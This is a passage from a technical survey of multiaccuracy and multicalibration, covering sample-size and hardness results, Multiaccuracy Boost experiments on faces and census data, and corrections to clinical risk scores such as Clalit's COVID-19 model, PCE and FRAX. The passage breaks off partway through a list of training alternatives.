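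The table gives the number of members each group needs, and a small group has that many only in a large dataset. A group that makes up 1% of the population reaches 2,950 members only when the dataset has about 295,000 people. A four-attribute group with a share of 1/256 requires about 755,000 people. The group with four independent traits that each occur in 5% of people requires about 470 million, more than the population of the United States. With 100,000 people and 390 members in each four-attribute group, Hoeffding's inequality guarantees all 62,200 averages only to within 0.14, compared with 0.07 for a single group of that size. Checking every group at once therefore doubles the margin, but even the margin for a single group is wide because the groups are small.

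For multiaccuracy, Hébert-Johnson and colleagues obtain a sample size of order log|C| / (α²γ), up to smaller logarithmic factors. Later bounds for multicalibration also grow logarithmically with the number of groups. In *Sample Complexity of Multicalibration for Multilevel Properties* (2026), the bound is the sum of a term that depends only on the target error ε and a term log|G|/ε², where G is the list of groups, so a longer list increases only the second term. For ordinary probabilities, *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* gives about 1/ε³ as the best possible dependence on ε.

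### When the data choose the bins

The calculation with Hoeffding's inequality is valid only if the groups are fixed before anyone looks at the data. This is true for multiaccuracy, where the algorithm checks only groups in C. For multicalibration, it checks the members of S whose current predictions fall in a certain bin, and those predictions depend on corrections it made using the same data, so these sets are not fixed in advance.

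In an extreme case, a predictor could memorise the sample, giving a 1 to everyone in it who had the outcome and a 0 to everyone who didn't. Every bin of every group would then look perfectly calibrated on that sample, because the same outcomes were used to sort people into bins and to check the calibration. The predictor might still be worthless on new people. The 2017 algorithm memorises far less than this, but each correction lets a little of the sample's noise affect how the next bins are defined.

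The crude solution is to collect a fresh sample for every correction. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues calculate that this would take a sample of order log|C| / (α⁶γ⁶). They reduce the sample needed with a tool from differential privacy, the study of how to publish statistics about a dataset without exposing any person in it. An algorithm is differentially private if replacing one person's record barely changes the probability of any output. They use this property to limit overfitting. An algorithm whose output depends so little on any single record cannot closely fit the noise in the sample, so what it finds there also holds, approximately, in the population.

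Restricting the algorithm's access to the data makes it private. For each group and bin, the algorithm submits its current average prediction as a guess. If the guess is close enough to the true average, the algorithm learns only that it passes. If the guess is far off, the algorithm receives a noisy estimate of the true average. Most guesses pass and reveal almost nothing, so the algorithm can make a great many of them. The noisy estimates reveal more, but each one leads to a correction, and the squared-distance argument limits the number of corrections. This reduces the sample size to order log|C| / (α^(11/2) γ^(3/2)).

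That result was a theoretical advance but no use as a guide to practice. With a tolerance of α = 0.05, a smallest group of γ = 1/256 of the population and 62,200 groups, the formula gives a sample size of about 650 billion people, leaving out constants. The logarithm of the number of groups contributes a factor of only 11, and the rest comes from the tolerance and the size of the smallest group.

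*Sample Complexity of Uniform Convergence for Multicalibration* (2020) instead limits the class of predictors that a learning algorithm may choose from. If the sample is large enough, the calibration errors measured on it are close to the true errors for every predictor in the class. This holds for any learning algorithm that chooses from the class, however it uses the data. But it only ensures that the measured and true errors are close, and both may be large.

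An institution can also set aside a sample that the algorithm never sees. The finished predictor fixes the bins before anyone looks at this sample, so the simple calculation applies again. With ten bins there are 622,000 pairs of group and bin, and checking all of them to within 0.05 takes about 3,400 people in each pair. If the predictor fails and the institution uses the sample to correct it, the same sample can no longer serve as an independent check.

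### Searching without a list

The number of groups matters much more for computation than for data. The 2017 algorithm goes through C one group at a time, so its running time is proportional to |C|. This is manageable for 62,200 groups, but richer classes are far larger. Suppose a dataset has 100 yes-or-no features, and each group is defined by a decision tree in which every person answers three questions. Such a tree contains seven questions and eight endpoints, each marked "member" or "not a member", which allows up to 100^7 × 2^8, or about 2.6 × 10^16, trees. By Hoeffding's inequality, only about 8,300 labelled members per group are enough for all of them. But a computer that checked a million groups a second would take about 800 years to complete one pass.

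Hébert-Johnson and colleagues avoid going through the list by turning the search into a standard learning problem. An agnostic learner looks for the rule in a class that best predicts some labels, without assuming that any rule in the class produced them. A weak agnostic learner only has to return a function whose correlation with the labels is at least τ whenever some rule in the class has a correlation of at least ρ. The value of τ may be much smaller than ρ, and the function need not belong to the class.

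The learner's labels come from the predictor's own errors. For a given bin, the algorithm labels each person in it (f(x) − y)/2 and everyone else 0. It represents each group S as a rule that equals +1 for members and −1 for everyone else. Before the search, it shifts all the predictions in the bin by the same amount so that their errors add up to about zero. If the predictions for members of S are then too high, those for the rest of the bin must be too low by about the same total. The rule for S multiplies the first error by +1 and the second by −1, so both add to its correlation with the labels. If the predictions for S are too low, the algorithm finds the error by running the learner again with the labels' signs reversed.

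In the four-cell example, everyone starts in the same bin with a prediction of 0.3. The rule "men" has zero correlation with the labels, and the rule "men under 60" has a correlation of 0.025. The function that equals +1 for men under 60 and women over 60, and −1 for everyone else, has a correlation of 0.05, the highest possible here. It isn't a conjunction, so it isn't in C, but a weak agnostic learner may return it. Lowering predictions by 0.1 where the function is +1 and raising them by 0.1 where it is −1 corrects all four cells in one step.

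The running time is now the learner's running time multiplied by a polynomial in 1/α, 1/λ and 1/γ. If a fast learner exists for C, the algorithm never has to list the groups. However, the learner must detect very weak correlations, because a violation may show up as a correlation of only α²λγ/2, which is about 2.4 × 10^−7 when α = λ = 0.05 and γ = 1/256.

### No way around agnostic learning

Hébert-Johnson and colleagues prove that multicalibration in general depends on agnostic learning, which is notoriously hard. They show that any fast algorithm for multicalibration would also yield a fast weak agnostic learner.

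Suppose that some labels between −1 and 1 are correlated with an unknown rule in C. The first step is to test whether a constant guess of +1 or −1 is already correlated with them. If not, the labels average close to zero overall but are noticeably positive on average in the group that the rule picks out. The next step is to train a multicalibrated predictor on these labels, with predictions also between −1 and 1. To be calibrated on the unknown group, it must give many of the group's members predictions well above zero. It is also calibrated on the whole population, so people with positive predictions have positive labels on average, and people with negative predictions have negative ones. The sign of the prediction is therefore correlated with the labels, by at least ρ/4 − 4α, even though the group was never identified.

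Under standard cryptographic assumptions, there are classes C for which every multicalibration algorithm needs at least |C|^t steps for some constant t > 0. The argument uses pseudorandom functions, which are easy to compute with a secret key but whose outputs look like coin flips to anyone without it. If C contains the groups that such functions pick out, and one of those groups determines the outcome, a multicalibrated predictor has to separate the people who have the outcome from those who don't. An algorithm that did this quickly could tell the function apart from coin flips without the key, which the assumptions rule out.

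### Is multiaccuracy any easier?

The proof used calibration, so it left open whether multiaccuracy might escape the difficulty, and the evidence at first suggested that it might. *How Global Calibration Strengthens Multiaccuracy* (Casacuberta, Gopalan and colleagues, 2025) constructs a case in which some rule in C has a correlation of 1/2 with the outcomes, but the output of a multiaccurate predictor carries no information about them, so no processing of that output can predict them better than chance. If the predictor is also calibrated on the whole population, guessing "yes" whenever the prediction exceeds 1/2 does at least as well as the best rule in C.

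A short argument by Blanc (2026), in *Robust Learning with Optimal Error*, helps to explain the figure of 1/2. Write outcomes and rules as +1 or −1, rescale the predictions f(x) to run from −1 to 1, and draw a random answer h(x) of +1 or −1 for each person with average f(x). A rule c disagrees with the outcomes at a rate of (1 − E[c·y])/2 and with the random answers at a rate of (1 − E[c·f])/2. The requirement

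P(h ≠ c) ≤ P(y ≠ c) + ε for every c in C

therefore rearranges to E[c·(y − f)] ≤ 2ε, which is multiaccuracy. In other words, multiaccuracy is the same thing as agnostic learning with randomised answers, provided that one measures the error against each rule and not against the outcomes.

That proviso matters because a rule with a correlation of 1/2 disagrees with the outcomes on a quarter of the population. The random answers may disagree with the rule on a different quarter, and then they disagree with the outcomes half the time. If the labels are corrupted, however, the goal is to agree with the rule. When an adversary has changed a fraction η of the labels that a rule produced, a learner that gives each person a fixed answer cannot guarantee an error below 2η against the rule. Blanc shows that random answers achieve an error of about η.

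*Agnostic Learning by Imitating* (Casacuberta, Gopalan and colleagues, November 2026) settled the question of how computationally hard multiaccuracy is. An algorithm that can request many multiaccurate predictors, for labels of its own choosing, can learn to predict as well as the best rule in C, even though a single such predictor may be useless for predicting outcomes.

Their example has n coin flips as features, and the outcome is the last flip. C contains only rules that ignore the order of the flips. A predictor that copies the first flip is multiaccurate, because every rule in C treats the first and last flips the same, but its forecast is a pure guess. The same is true of a predictor that copies the second flip. The average of t such predictors, each copying a different flip, is also multiaccurate, and its squared error is 1 + 1/t, compared with 2 for each predictor alone and 1 − 1/n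 for the best rule in C.

Averaging alone fails if the source keeps returning the same predictor, so the algorithm requires each new predictor to be multiaccurate separately among people with similar values of the running average. (ChatGPT-5.6 Sol, an AI model, suggested this conditioning step.) After about 1/ε⁵ requests for predictors with a tolerance of order ε², the result is within ε of the best rule in C. Agnostic learning was already known to be enough for multiaccuracy, so the two problems are equally hard up to polynomial factors. Choosing multiaccuracy over multicalibration can save much work on a particular dataset, but it doesn't remove the difficulty of learning a hard class.

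### Conjunctions, scores and trees

The theory poses no practical problem for short conjunctions. Each person in the ten-attribute dataset belongs to 385 groups, so one pass over 100,000 people takes about 38.5 million additions. With 100 attributes and conjunctions of up to four, each person belongs to about 4.1 million groups, so a pass takes roughly 10,000 times as long, which is slow but possible.

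When the list of groups is short enough, multiaccuracy doesn't need a special algorithm. In a logistic regression with one indicator variable per group, the fitted coefficients make the residuals sum to zero within every group, which is multiaccuracy on the training data. Casacuberta and colleagues point out that standard regression and calibration software can also add calibration over the whole population with little extra effort, but can't easily provide full multicalibration.

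Groups defined by a weighted score are harder to learn, such as everyone whose weighted sum of income, age and debt exceeds a threshold. *Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Stavropoulos, 2026) cites a lower bound of d^Ω(1/ε²) on the time to learn such rules agnostically from d normally distributed features. The bound applies to algorithms that use the data only through approximate averages, including gradient descent and many other common methods. At ε = 0.1, the exponent is of order 100.

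Faster algorithms can find a rule that makes slightly more errors than the best one, say 10% more. But they help little in finding a good predictor's errors, because its residuals look almost random. If the best rule has a correlation of 0.025 with the residuals, it is wrong 48.75% of the time, and a rule that makes 10% more errors would be wrong 53.6% of the time, which is worse than guessing.

For decision trees, practitioners use software that adds one question at a time, always picking the feature that best separates the labels. This is fast and often works, but it comes with no guarantee, and it can miss cases like the four-cell example. Neither sex nor age separates the errors by itself, so if the dataset also has 98 irrelevant features, noise will decide the first question, and it will be about sex or age only about one time in fifty. When the search finds nothing, C may still contain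 a group with a large error.

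## Multiaccuracy tested on faces and incomes, 2018 to 2019

The 2017 results were theoretical. Kim and colleagues turned the weaker requirement, multiaccuracy, into a procedure that a company could run, and tried it on photographs, census records and simulated diseases. They designed it for someone who has bought access to a classifier but can't see inside it or retrain it, and who has a few hundred or a few thousand labelled examples from the population they want to use it on. They looked for the classifier's errors with standard learning methods: ridge regression (linear regression with a penalty on large coefficients) and shallow decision trees.

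### Multiaccuracy Boost

The algorithm, Multiaccuracy Boost, starts from the existing model's predictions f(x) and repeats four steps:

1. Give the labelled examples to the auditor, the learning method that searches for errors. It fits a function h to the differences f(x) − y, so h(x) is positive where predictions are too high and negative where they are too low.
2. Fit two more such functions, one using only the people whom the original model labelled positive (a prediction above 1/2) and one using only those it labelled negative.
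3. Keep whichever of the three functions correlates best with the differences. If the correlation is α or less, stop.
4. Otherwise, take everyone in the set on which that function was fitted and multiply the odds of their predictions, f/(1 − f), by e^(−ηh(x)), where η is a step size.

With η = 0.5 and h(x) = 1, for example, a prediction of 0.3 falls to 0.21 and a prediction of 0.9 falls to 0.85. Predictions stay between 0 and 1 without clipping because the update acts on the odds.

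The proof that the algorithm stops resembles the 2017 proof, but uses cross-entropy in place of squared distance. Cross-entropy is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the model assigned to the actual outcome, and it can't go below zero. With η = α/4, every update lowers it by at least α²/16. If the starting model predicts 1/2 for everyone, its cross-entropy is about 0.69, so with α = 0.05 the algorithm makes at most about 4,400 updates.

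In practice the algorithm needed far fewer updates. For the face experiments, Kim and colleagues had the auditor fit the derivative of the cross-entropy, which puts more weight on confident mistakes than the residual does. If a person has the outcome, lowering the prediction from 0.5 to 0.1 increases the size of the residual from 0.5 to 0.9, but that of the derivative from 2 to 10. When the auditor can fit this derivative well, the number of updates grows only with log(1/α). The two face experiments took seven and five updates.

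### How much harm "do no harm" allows

A buyer of such a correction would want to know that it won't damage predictions that were already good. Kim and colleagues prove a "do-no-harm" theorem about classification error, the share of people whom the model puts on the wrong side of 1/2. Suppose that a group S makes up at least a fraction γ of the population, that the auditor tests S itself, and that α is at most β × γ. Then

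new error on S ≤ 3 × (old error on S) + 4β.

The separate searches among predicted positives and negatives make this possible. Without them, a classifier that was perfect on a group where half the members had the outcome could end up predicting 1/2 for every member, and its average prediction on the group would still be right.

The factor of 3 comes from a short counting argument. Among the members of S whom the old model labelled positive, a share τ were mistakes. The auditor checks this set by itself, so the new average prediction can't fall much below the true rate, 1 − τ. Anyone with the outcome whom the new model labels negative has a prediction of at most 1/2, which lowers the sum of the predictions by at least 1/2 compared with a prediction of 1. Only the people without the outcome, a share τ of the set, can offset this, by at most 1 each. The new mistakes are therefore at most 2τ,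 and the old ones, if they all remain, add another τ. The same reasoning covers the predicted negatives, and the auditor's tolerance adds the 4β.

The guarantee is weak. If the old error is 10% and β is 0.05, the new error can be as high as 50%, no better than flipping a coin. If the old error is above a third, the bound exceeds 100%. The bound is informative only for groups on which the model is already accurate, and only when α is very small. Getting β down to 0.01 for a group that makes up 5% of the population requires an α of 0.0005, and estimating correlations that precisely takes on the order of 1/α², or four million, labelled examples per update.

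Kim and colleagues call the bound very pessimistic and say they don't expect any increase in error, in theory or in practice, but error did increase in some cases in their own face experiments.

### Faces

Kim, Ghorbani and Zou trained a neural network on CelebA, a set of more than 200,000 face images, to label faces as male or female. It was right on 98.4% of the test images. They then audited it on LFW+a, whose demographic mix resembles CelebA's, and on PPB, Buolamwini and Gebru's portraits of members of parliament.

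The auditor was a ridge regression whose features did not include race, skin type or gender. Gender was the label, however, so the model's errors revealed it during the audit, and only race and skin type were hidden. For comparison, Kim and colleagues also retrained the network's last two layers on the same audit images, which requires access to the model's internals.

On LFW+a, with 6,880 test images, the error rates in per cent were:

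| Group | Share of images | Original | Multiaccuracy Boost | Retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 21.0 | 23.1 | 11.3 | 11.2 |
| Men | 79.0 | 0.7 | 3.2 | 1.9 |
| Black women | 2.1 | 20.4 | 8.2 | 11.6 |
| Black men | 2.7 | 2.1 | 4.3 | 4.3 |
| Non-black women | 18.8 | 23.4 | 11.7 | 11.1 |
| Non-black men | 76.3 | 0.6 | 3.2 | 1.8 |
| Everyone | 100 | 5.4 | 4.9 | 3.8 |

(The paper's own table swaps the shares of black men and non-black women. It also gives the overall error after correction as 4.1%, but its figures for women and men imply 4.9%.)

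Women's error rate halved while men's more than quadrupled. Since there are almost four times as many men in the data, the two changes nearly cancel, with about 170 fewer women and about 135 more men misclassified. Retraining lowered women's error rate just as much and raised men's about half as much.

Part of the gain may come simply from labelling more faces female. The original model labelled too many faces male, so any shift towards "female" would raise accuracy for women and lower it for men, whatever their race. Kim and colleagues did not report how accurate the model would have been if they had only moved its threshold.

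The original model's error rate was 10.2% for black people and 5.1% for everyone else, mostly because the model was bad at recognising women, who make up 43% of the black people in the data and 20% of the others. Black women had a slightly lower error rate than other women.

PPB is a harder test of data efficiency, with 855 images for the audit and 415 for the test:

| Group | Share of images | Original | Multiaccuracy Boost | Retraining |
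|---|---|---|---|---|
| Darker-skinned women | 21.4 | 39.8 | 12.5 | 6.8 |
| Darker-skinned men | 25.0 | 1.0 | 2.9 | 1.9 |
| Lighter-skinned women | 23.2 | 5.2 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Lighter-skinned men | 30.4 | 0.0 | 0.8 | 0.0 |
| Everyone | 100 | 9.9 | 3.9 | 2.2 |

These percentages represent small numbers of people. The test set had about 88 darker-skinned women, of whom the original model misclassified 35, the corrected model 11 and the retrained model 6. The drop from 35 to 11 is far too large to be luck, but the corrected and retrained models differ by only five people. The increase in errors for men is even less certain, because it is only three more mistakes among about 230 men.

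In the paper's best result, the algorithm used fewer than a thousand images and no skin-type labels to remove about two thirds of the errors on the group for which the commercial services had been least accurate. The test conditions were favourable because the audit and test images came from the same collection of official portraits, so some of the improvement must come from adapting the model to that kind of photograph. Kim and colleagues make a similar point when they suggest using their method as a lightweight way to adapt a model to new data.

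Retraining still performed better overall than Multiaccuracy Boost on both collections. With a smaller audit set, Multiaccuracy Boost did better, especially on the groups with the highest initial error. So the case for the method is strongest when labelled data are very scarce or when the model's owner won't let anyone retrain it.

### What the auditor can see

Ridge regression works poorly on raw pixels, so the auditor needs a shorter numerical description of each face. Kim and colleagues used a variational autoencoder, a network trained to compress images and then reconstruct them. This training encourages it to keep any visible feature, including skin colour. They compared its descriptions with ones taken from inside the gender classifier, which might have discarded features that didn't help it classify gender on CelebA.

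On PPB, the autoencoder left 12.5% of darker-skinned women misclassified, compared with 13.6% when the auditor used the classifier's last layer and 17.0% when it used the second-to-last layer. Kim and colleagues conclude that the autoencoder works best and connect this with the argument that a fair predictor needs access to sensitive information. The evidence is thin, because 17.0% and 12.5% differ by four people. On LFW+a, the autoencoder's overall error, corrected to 4.9%, is slightly worse than the second-to-last layer's 4.5%. The comparison does support their more modest claim that the method works with different descriptions as long as they are rich enough.

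A developer can also use the auditor to find likely errors by sorting the images by the size of h(x), which estimates how wrong the prediction for x is. In the first round on PPB, the three highest-scoring images were all of women, both black and white, and the lowest-scoring ones were all of men in suits. Kim and colleagues suggest that the classifier had learned to treat a suit as a sign of a man. In the second round, after one correction, the top images were all of darker-skinned women. A few images are only anecdotal evidence, but a developer who saw them would know which images to collect next. This is useful because CelebA has no race labels, so a developer with only CelebA could not have calculated the error rates by race.

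### Incomes and simulated diseases

The other two experiments used tabular data, with decision trees as auditors. The Adult dataset records 14 attributes for 45,222 people, and the task is to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000. Kim and colleagues removed race and gender, trained a small neural network on 27,145 people, audited it on 3,017 and tested it on 15,060. The algorithm took 50 rounds.

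The disease experiment used data on 40,000 people from the UK Biobank, a medical research database, with 60 features each. The outcomes were synthetic, computed with a different polynomial of the features for each combination of sex and age. The network trained on 32,000 people and the auditor received 4,000. Neither was given sex or age.

In both experiments they also trained a separate network for each of the four groups on the audit data. The error rates, in per cent, were:

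| Group | Share | Original | Multiaccuracy Boost | Separate models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Income** | | | | |
| White men | 62.9 | 24.9 | 18.3 | 25.3 |
| White women | 27.4 | 9.8 | 7.3 | 10.2 |
| Black men | 4.9 | 15.8 | 13.9 | 15.3 |
| Black women | 4.8 | 4.8 | 4.5 | 5.5 |
| Everyone | 100 | 19.3 | 14.7 | 19.7 |
| **Simulated disease** | | | | |
| Older women | 15.0 | 36.8 | 26.5 | 37.6 |
| Older men | 19.7 | 10.9 | 9.0 | 10.3 |
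| Younger women | 24.6 | 24.9 | 22.7 | 29.3 |
| Younger men | 40.7 | 12.8 | 11.6 | 11.3 |
| Everyone | 100 | 18.9 | 16.0 | 19.5 |

No group's accuracy fell in either experiment, but the income result is weak evidence that the correction protects minorities. White men had the highest error rate before the correction and account for about nine tenths of the mistakes it removed. Among the roughly 720 black women in the test set, it removed about two mistakes.

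A correction that helps nearly everyone suggests that the original network hadn't learned all it could from its features. Kim and colleagues concede that poor training of the initial models may explain some of their findings, but they doubt it explains all of them. If the starting model is weak, fifty rounds of small decision trees in effect finish its training, and overall accuracy would rise whether or not the errors were related to demographic groups.

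The disease experiment is closer to multiaccuracy's intended use. Older women were the smallest group and had by far the highest error, which the auditor cut by ten points without access to anyone's age or sex. However, Kim and colleagues designed the data to have this kind of structure.

The separate models are a weak comparison. In the income experiment, the network for black women was trained on about 145 examples, while the original network was trained on 27,145 people of all groups. In the disease experiment, older women's outcomes followed the simplest of the four rules, a first-degree polynomial, yet the network trained on about 600 of them did no better than the original. The results confirm that splitting a small dataset by group is a bad idea, but they don't show how well separate models would do with all the training data.

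### One step instead of fifty

Later work has simplified the procedure. Bruns-Smith, Xie and Feller (2025), in *Ridge Boosting is Both Robust and Efficient*, fit a single ridge regression to the residuals of an existing model and add the result to its predictions. They prove that on the sample used for fitting, this multiplies the multiaccuracy error by at most

max over j of λ / (λ + σ_j²),

where λ is the ridge penalty and the σ_j² are the eigenvalues of ΦᵀΦ, with Φ the table of everyone's features.

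When the features are membership indicators for groups that don't overlap, the eigenvalues in the formula are the group sizes. With λ = 10, the correction leaves 10/400, or 2.5%, of the error for a group of 390 people and 10/16, or 62.5%, for a group of six. A smaller penalty would remove more of the error on the six people in the sample, but much of what it removed would be noise. With d features and n examples, the remaining error on new people is of order √(d/n).

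Bruns-Smith and colleagues point out that this part isn't fundamentally new, since Kim and colleagues had already analysed boosting with ridge regression. The main contribution of Bruns-Smith and colleagues concerns estimates for other populations. Suppose researchers have health data from New York and want the average outcome in Raleigh, where people with the same features have the same risks but the mix of people differs. If the test class C contains the function that reweights New York's population to look like Raleigh's, a multiaccurate predictor gets Raleigh's average right. Bruns-Smith and colleagues show that a single ridge step does this for every target population whose weights are linear in the chosen features. They also show that, in large samples, the estimate for each target has the lowest variance that an unbiased method can achieve.

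The method estimates average income at each age from 65 to 89 using the 2018 American Community Survey, with one model for all 25 estimates. Without the correction, estimated income falls by $11,000 between ages 65 and 89. The corrected curve is much flatter, which better fits an economic model of pensions and social security, though nobody knows the true curve. The method still needs a good way to choose the penalty.

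Long, Alghamdi and colleagues, in *Kernel Multiaccuracy*, also correct the predictions in one step. For each new person, they average the model's errors on labelled people, giving more weight to those with similar features, and add a scaled version of this average to the prediction. On US census tasks, this method usually matched or beat a package based on Multiaccuracy Boost at reducing multiaccuracy error, without making the model worse at ranking people. They acknowledge that the comparison favours their method, because they measured the error with the same kind of similarity function they used to correct it.

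### When nobody recorded the group

When race or sex is missing from the data, other features often contain the same information. For example, the Adult data still include a relationship attribute with values such as "husband" and "wife" after gender is removed. Long and colleagues can also flag the people for whom a model is probably wrong without naming any group. Their weighted average had a correlation of 0.83 with the model's actual errors on a synthetic dataset.

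Checking the result for a particular group requires labels showing who belongs to it. Kim and colleagues could report error rates for darker-skinned women only because Buolamwini and Gebru's portraits came with skin-type labels. A hospital that has never recorded race can run the correction, but it can't calculate the error for black patients before or after the correction.

Bharti, Clemens-Sewall and colleagues (2025), in *Multiaccuracy and Multicalibration via Proxy Groups*, ask what such an institution can still guarantee. They assume that it has features and outcomes, while somebody else has features and group membership for a different sample and uses them to train a proxy, a rule that guesses membership from the features. The institution learns how often the proxy is wrong, but never sees outcomes and true membership together. Write e for the share of the whole population that the proxy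 misclassifies and MSE for the model's mean squared error. Then

error on the true group ≤ error on the proxy group + min(e, √(MSE × e)).

The two errors can differ only because of people the proxy misclassifies, and each contributes at most 1 to the difference, which gives the term e. The square root comes from the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality and is smaller than e when the model predicts outcomes better than the proxy predicts membership. For example, if the proxy is wrong about 12% of people and the model's mean squared error is 0.05, the extra term is 0.077. The bound holds for multiaccuracy and for multicalibration, measured by the expected calibration error. Bharti and colleagues prove that it is tight, meaning that in some cases the true error equals the bound.

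Correcting the model on the proxy groups lowers the error there, and so lowers the bound, as long as the model's squared error doesn't rise. Bharti and colleagues tested this on California census data and on 127,118 chest X-rays, using decision trees as the models to be corrected. The figures are upper limits on the multicalibration error over all the true groups:

| Task | Hidden attribute | Before | After |
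|---|---|---|---|
| Income above $50,000 | Race | 0.21 | 0.13 |
| Public health insurance | Sex | 0.25 | 0.09 |
| Fluid around the lungs, from X-rays | Race and sex | 0.42 | 0.13 |

The improvement is large, but the remaining guarantee means little for small groups because both errors in the bound are weighted by group size. In the income task, the proxy for black women was wrong about only 2.7% of people. Black people make up about 6% of Californians, so a proxy that never labelled anyone a black woman would be wrong about roughly as many. A limit of 0.13 does not protect black women, because their weighted error can't exceed their share of the population, which is already well below that limit.

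For a large group, the main obstacle is error in the proxy. The proxy for white women in the income task misclassified 12.2% of people, which probably accounts for most of the remaining 0.13. Only a better proxy or a much more accurate model would reduce that figure. An institution that wants a useful guarantee for a small group will probably have to record group membership for at least some people.

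The decision trees were also the only models that benefited from adjustment. Every model Bharti and colleagues tried, on the census data and on the X-rays, was already multiaccurate on both the true groups and the proxies. The logistic regressions, the random forests and the neural network trained directly on the X-rays were also well calibrated on both, so adjusting them did not help.

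## Multicalibration in clinical risk scores, from 2020

Medicine adopted these corrections early because doctors already act on predicted probabilities. Many treatments start when a patient's predicted risk passes a threshold, such as a 10% risk of heart attack or stroke within ten years. If a score underestimates a group's risk, people in that group must be at higher risk than others before they get the same treatment.

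Such errors can be large even in established scores. *SCORE2 cardiovascular risk prediction models in an ethnic and socioeconomic diverse population* compares the predictions of SCORE2, a European heart-risk score, with outcomes in the Netherlands. Dutch men had 1.09 to 1.45 times as many events as predicted, depending on their socioeconomic status, and Surinamese men had 1.88 to 2.53 times as many.

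Suppose the score is off by the same factor for everyone in a group, and take two men who each have a true risk of 15%. The man in the Dutch group, where the ratio is 1.09, gets a score of 13.8%, which is above the 10% threshold for treatment. The man in the Surinamese group, where the ratio is 2.53, gets a score of 5.9% and is not treated. His true risk would have to be above 25% for his score to reach 10%.

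The most common measure of a clinical score, the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), can't reveal this problem because it measures discrimination, meaning how well the score ranks people. It is the probability that a randomly chosen person who has the event got a higher score than a randomly chosen person who doesn't. Multiplying every score in a group by 2.53 leaves the ranking within the group unchanged, so the group's AUROC is the same whether its members get treatment or not.

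### A COVID score without COVID patients

In early 2020, Clalit Health Services, which insures more than half of Israel's population, wanted to know which of its members were most likely to die if they caught COVID-19. It had detailed records on its members but no COVID patients to learn from. In *Developing a COVID-19 mortality risk prediction model*, Barda, Riesel and colleagues (2020) describe how they built a risk score anyway.

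They first trained a model made of decision trees to predict who would go to hospital with a severe respiratory infection or sepsis within a year, using data on 1,050,000 members over the age of ten. Of these, 11,718 (1.1%) did. On 315,000 members held back for testing, the model had an AUROC of 0.820. They hoped that the people it ranked highest would also be the most vulnerable to COVID, but its probabilities were for those earlier conditions, not for COVID.

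To correct the probabilities, the researchers used death rates among confirmed patients in China, which the Chinese health authorities had published by age group and by sex. They first adjusted these rates for the different mix of ages and sexes in Israel. Then they ran an adapted version of the 2017 algorithm until every group's average prediction matched its target rate to within 1%.

Barda and colleagues call this multicalibration, but it is multiaccuracy, because it corrects only group averages. The multiaccuracy algorithm uses outcomes only to calculate the average in each group, so published averages could replace individual patients' outcomes. Multicalibration would have required the death rate among people at each level of predicted risk. No Chinese report could have supplied those rates, because nobody had run Clalit's model on Chinese patients.

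The score went into use around mid-March 2020, just before Israel's first COVID death. A few months later, Barda and colleagues could test it on 4,179 Clalit patients diagnosed by mid-April, of whom 143 had died. The AUROC was 0.943. The original model's probabilities had been too low for COVID deaths, and the corrected ones were much closer to the observed rates. The table compares two thresholds with the criteria of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), which count anyone aged 65 or over, or with any of a list of conditions, as high risk. The last two rows are simple age rules, calculated from the study's own table of patients:

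| Rule for "high risk" | Patients flagged | Deaths among those flagged, as a share of all deaths | Death rate among those flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted risk of 5% or more | 15% | 88% | 20% |
| Predicted risk of 10% or more | 8% | 71% | 30% |
| CDC criteria | 40% | 98% | 8% |
| Aged 70 or over | 13% | 82% | 21% |
| Aged 80 or over | 7% | 61% | 31% |

The CDC criteria would have caught about 14 more of the deaths than the 5% threshold, but they would have flagged about 1,000 more people. Flagging fewer people is an advantage for a health service that has to decide whom to telephone. However, the age rules perform almost as well as the model, so most of its success on these patients may be due to COVID killing mainly old people.

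Clalit staff telephoned members with a predicted risk of 10% or more, about 4.3% of members over the age of ten, and sent a text message to everyone above 5%. Clalit also used the score to help decide who got tested first and which patients doctors should reconsider for hospital admission.

Barda and colleagues had also planned to correct the predictions for people with particular chronic illnesses, but dropped this because they doubted the quality of the Chinese data. They say the most important limitation is that, without patient data, nobody could test the score before doctors used it. Clinicians could only check whether its predictions looked sensible.

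### Heart and fracture scores in hundreds of groups

The COVID score involved only age and sex. In *Addressing bias in prediction models by improving subpopulation calibration*, Barda, Yona and colleagues (2021) tried the approach on hundreds of groups, formed by intersecting age, sex, ethnicity, socioeconomic status and immigration history. They corrected two established scores: the Pooled Cohort Equations (PCE), which predict heart attacks and strokes, and FRAX, which predicts fractures caused by osteoporosis.

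They measured calibration-in-the-large, a ratio that compares a group's average predicted risk with its observed risk and is ideally 1. For the population as a whole, the ratio was 1.01 for the PCE and 0.99 for FRAX after a local adjustment. Many of the groups were much further off. In preliminary results from 2019, the middle three fifths of the groups fell in these ranges:

| Score | Patients | Before correction | After correction | Change in AUROC |
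|---|---|---|---|---|
| PCE | 1,021,041 | 0.81 to 1.49 | 0.97 to 1.07 | +0.12% |
| FRAX | 1,116,324 | 0.87 to 1.25 | 0.95 to 1.03 | +0.31% |

So adjusting a score to fit a country's overall rate can leave large errors in its subgroups, and correcting those errors didn't make the score worse at ranking patients. In the final results, the variance of the ratio across groups fell by 98.8% for the PCE and 94.3% for FRAX. The standard deviation, which is easier to interpret, fell by 89% and 76%. Since the ratio compares averages, these figures too are evidence for multiaccuracy.

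Each group had at least 5,000 people, according to the review *Bias Mitigation Across the Healthcare Artificial Intelligence Lifecycle*. If 5% of a group that size have an event, there are 250 events, enough to estimate the ratio to within about 12%. A group of 390 people, the size of a four-attribute group in a dataset of 100,000, would have about 20 events and a margin of error of about 44%. The study therefore shows that the correction works for hundreds of intersections when a health service has a million records, but few health services have that many.

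The review also points out that the researchers tested the corrected scores on patients the algorithm had never seen, but who all came from Clalit. Kapash, Barda and colleagues (2025), in *Multiaccuracy for Subpopulation Calibration Over Distribution Shift in Medical Prediction Models*, tested corrected models on populations that differed from the original one, simulating a change of place and time in one experiment and migration in the other. On average, the correction still reduced the mean error in calibration-in-the-large by 71.8% and its variance by 70.7%. Several of the same people worked on both studies, so a test by an independent hospital would be more convincing.

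### Changing the training instead

The PCE and FRAX came to Clalit from outside. A hospital that trains a model on its own patients may have less to correct, and Pfohl, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *A comparison of approaches to improve worst-case predictive model performance*, give some reason to doubt that special methods will help it much. They compared ordinary training on all patients with several alternatives:

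- training a separate model for each group;
- sampling equally from every group during training;
- choosing the model that does best on its worst group;
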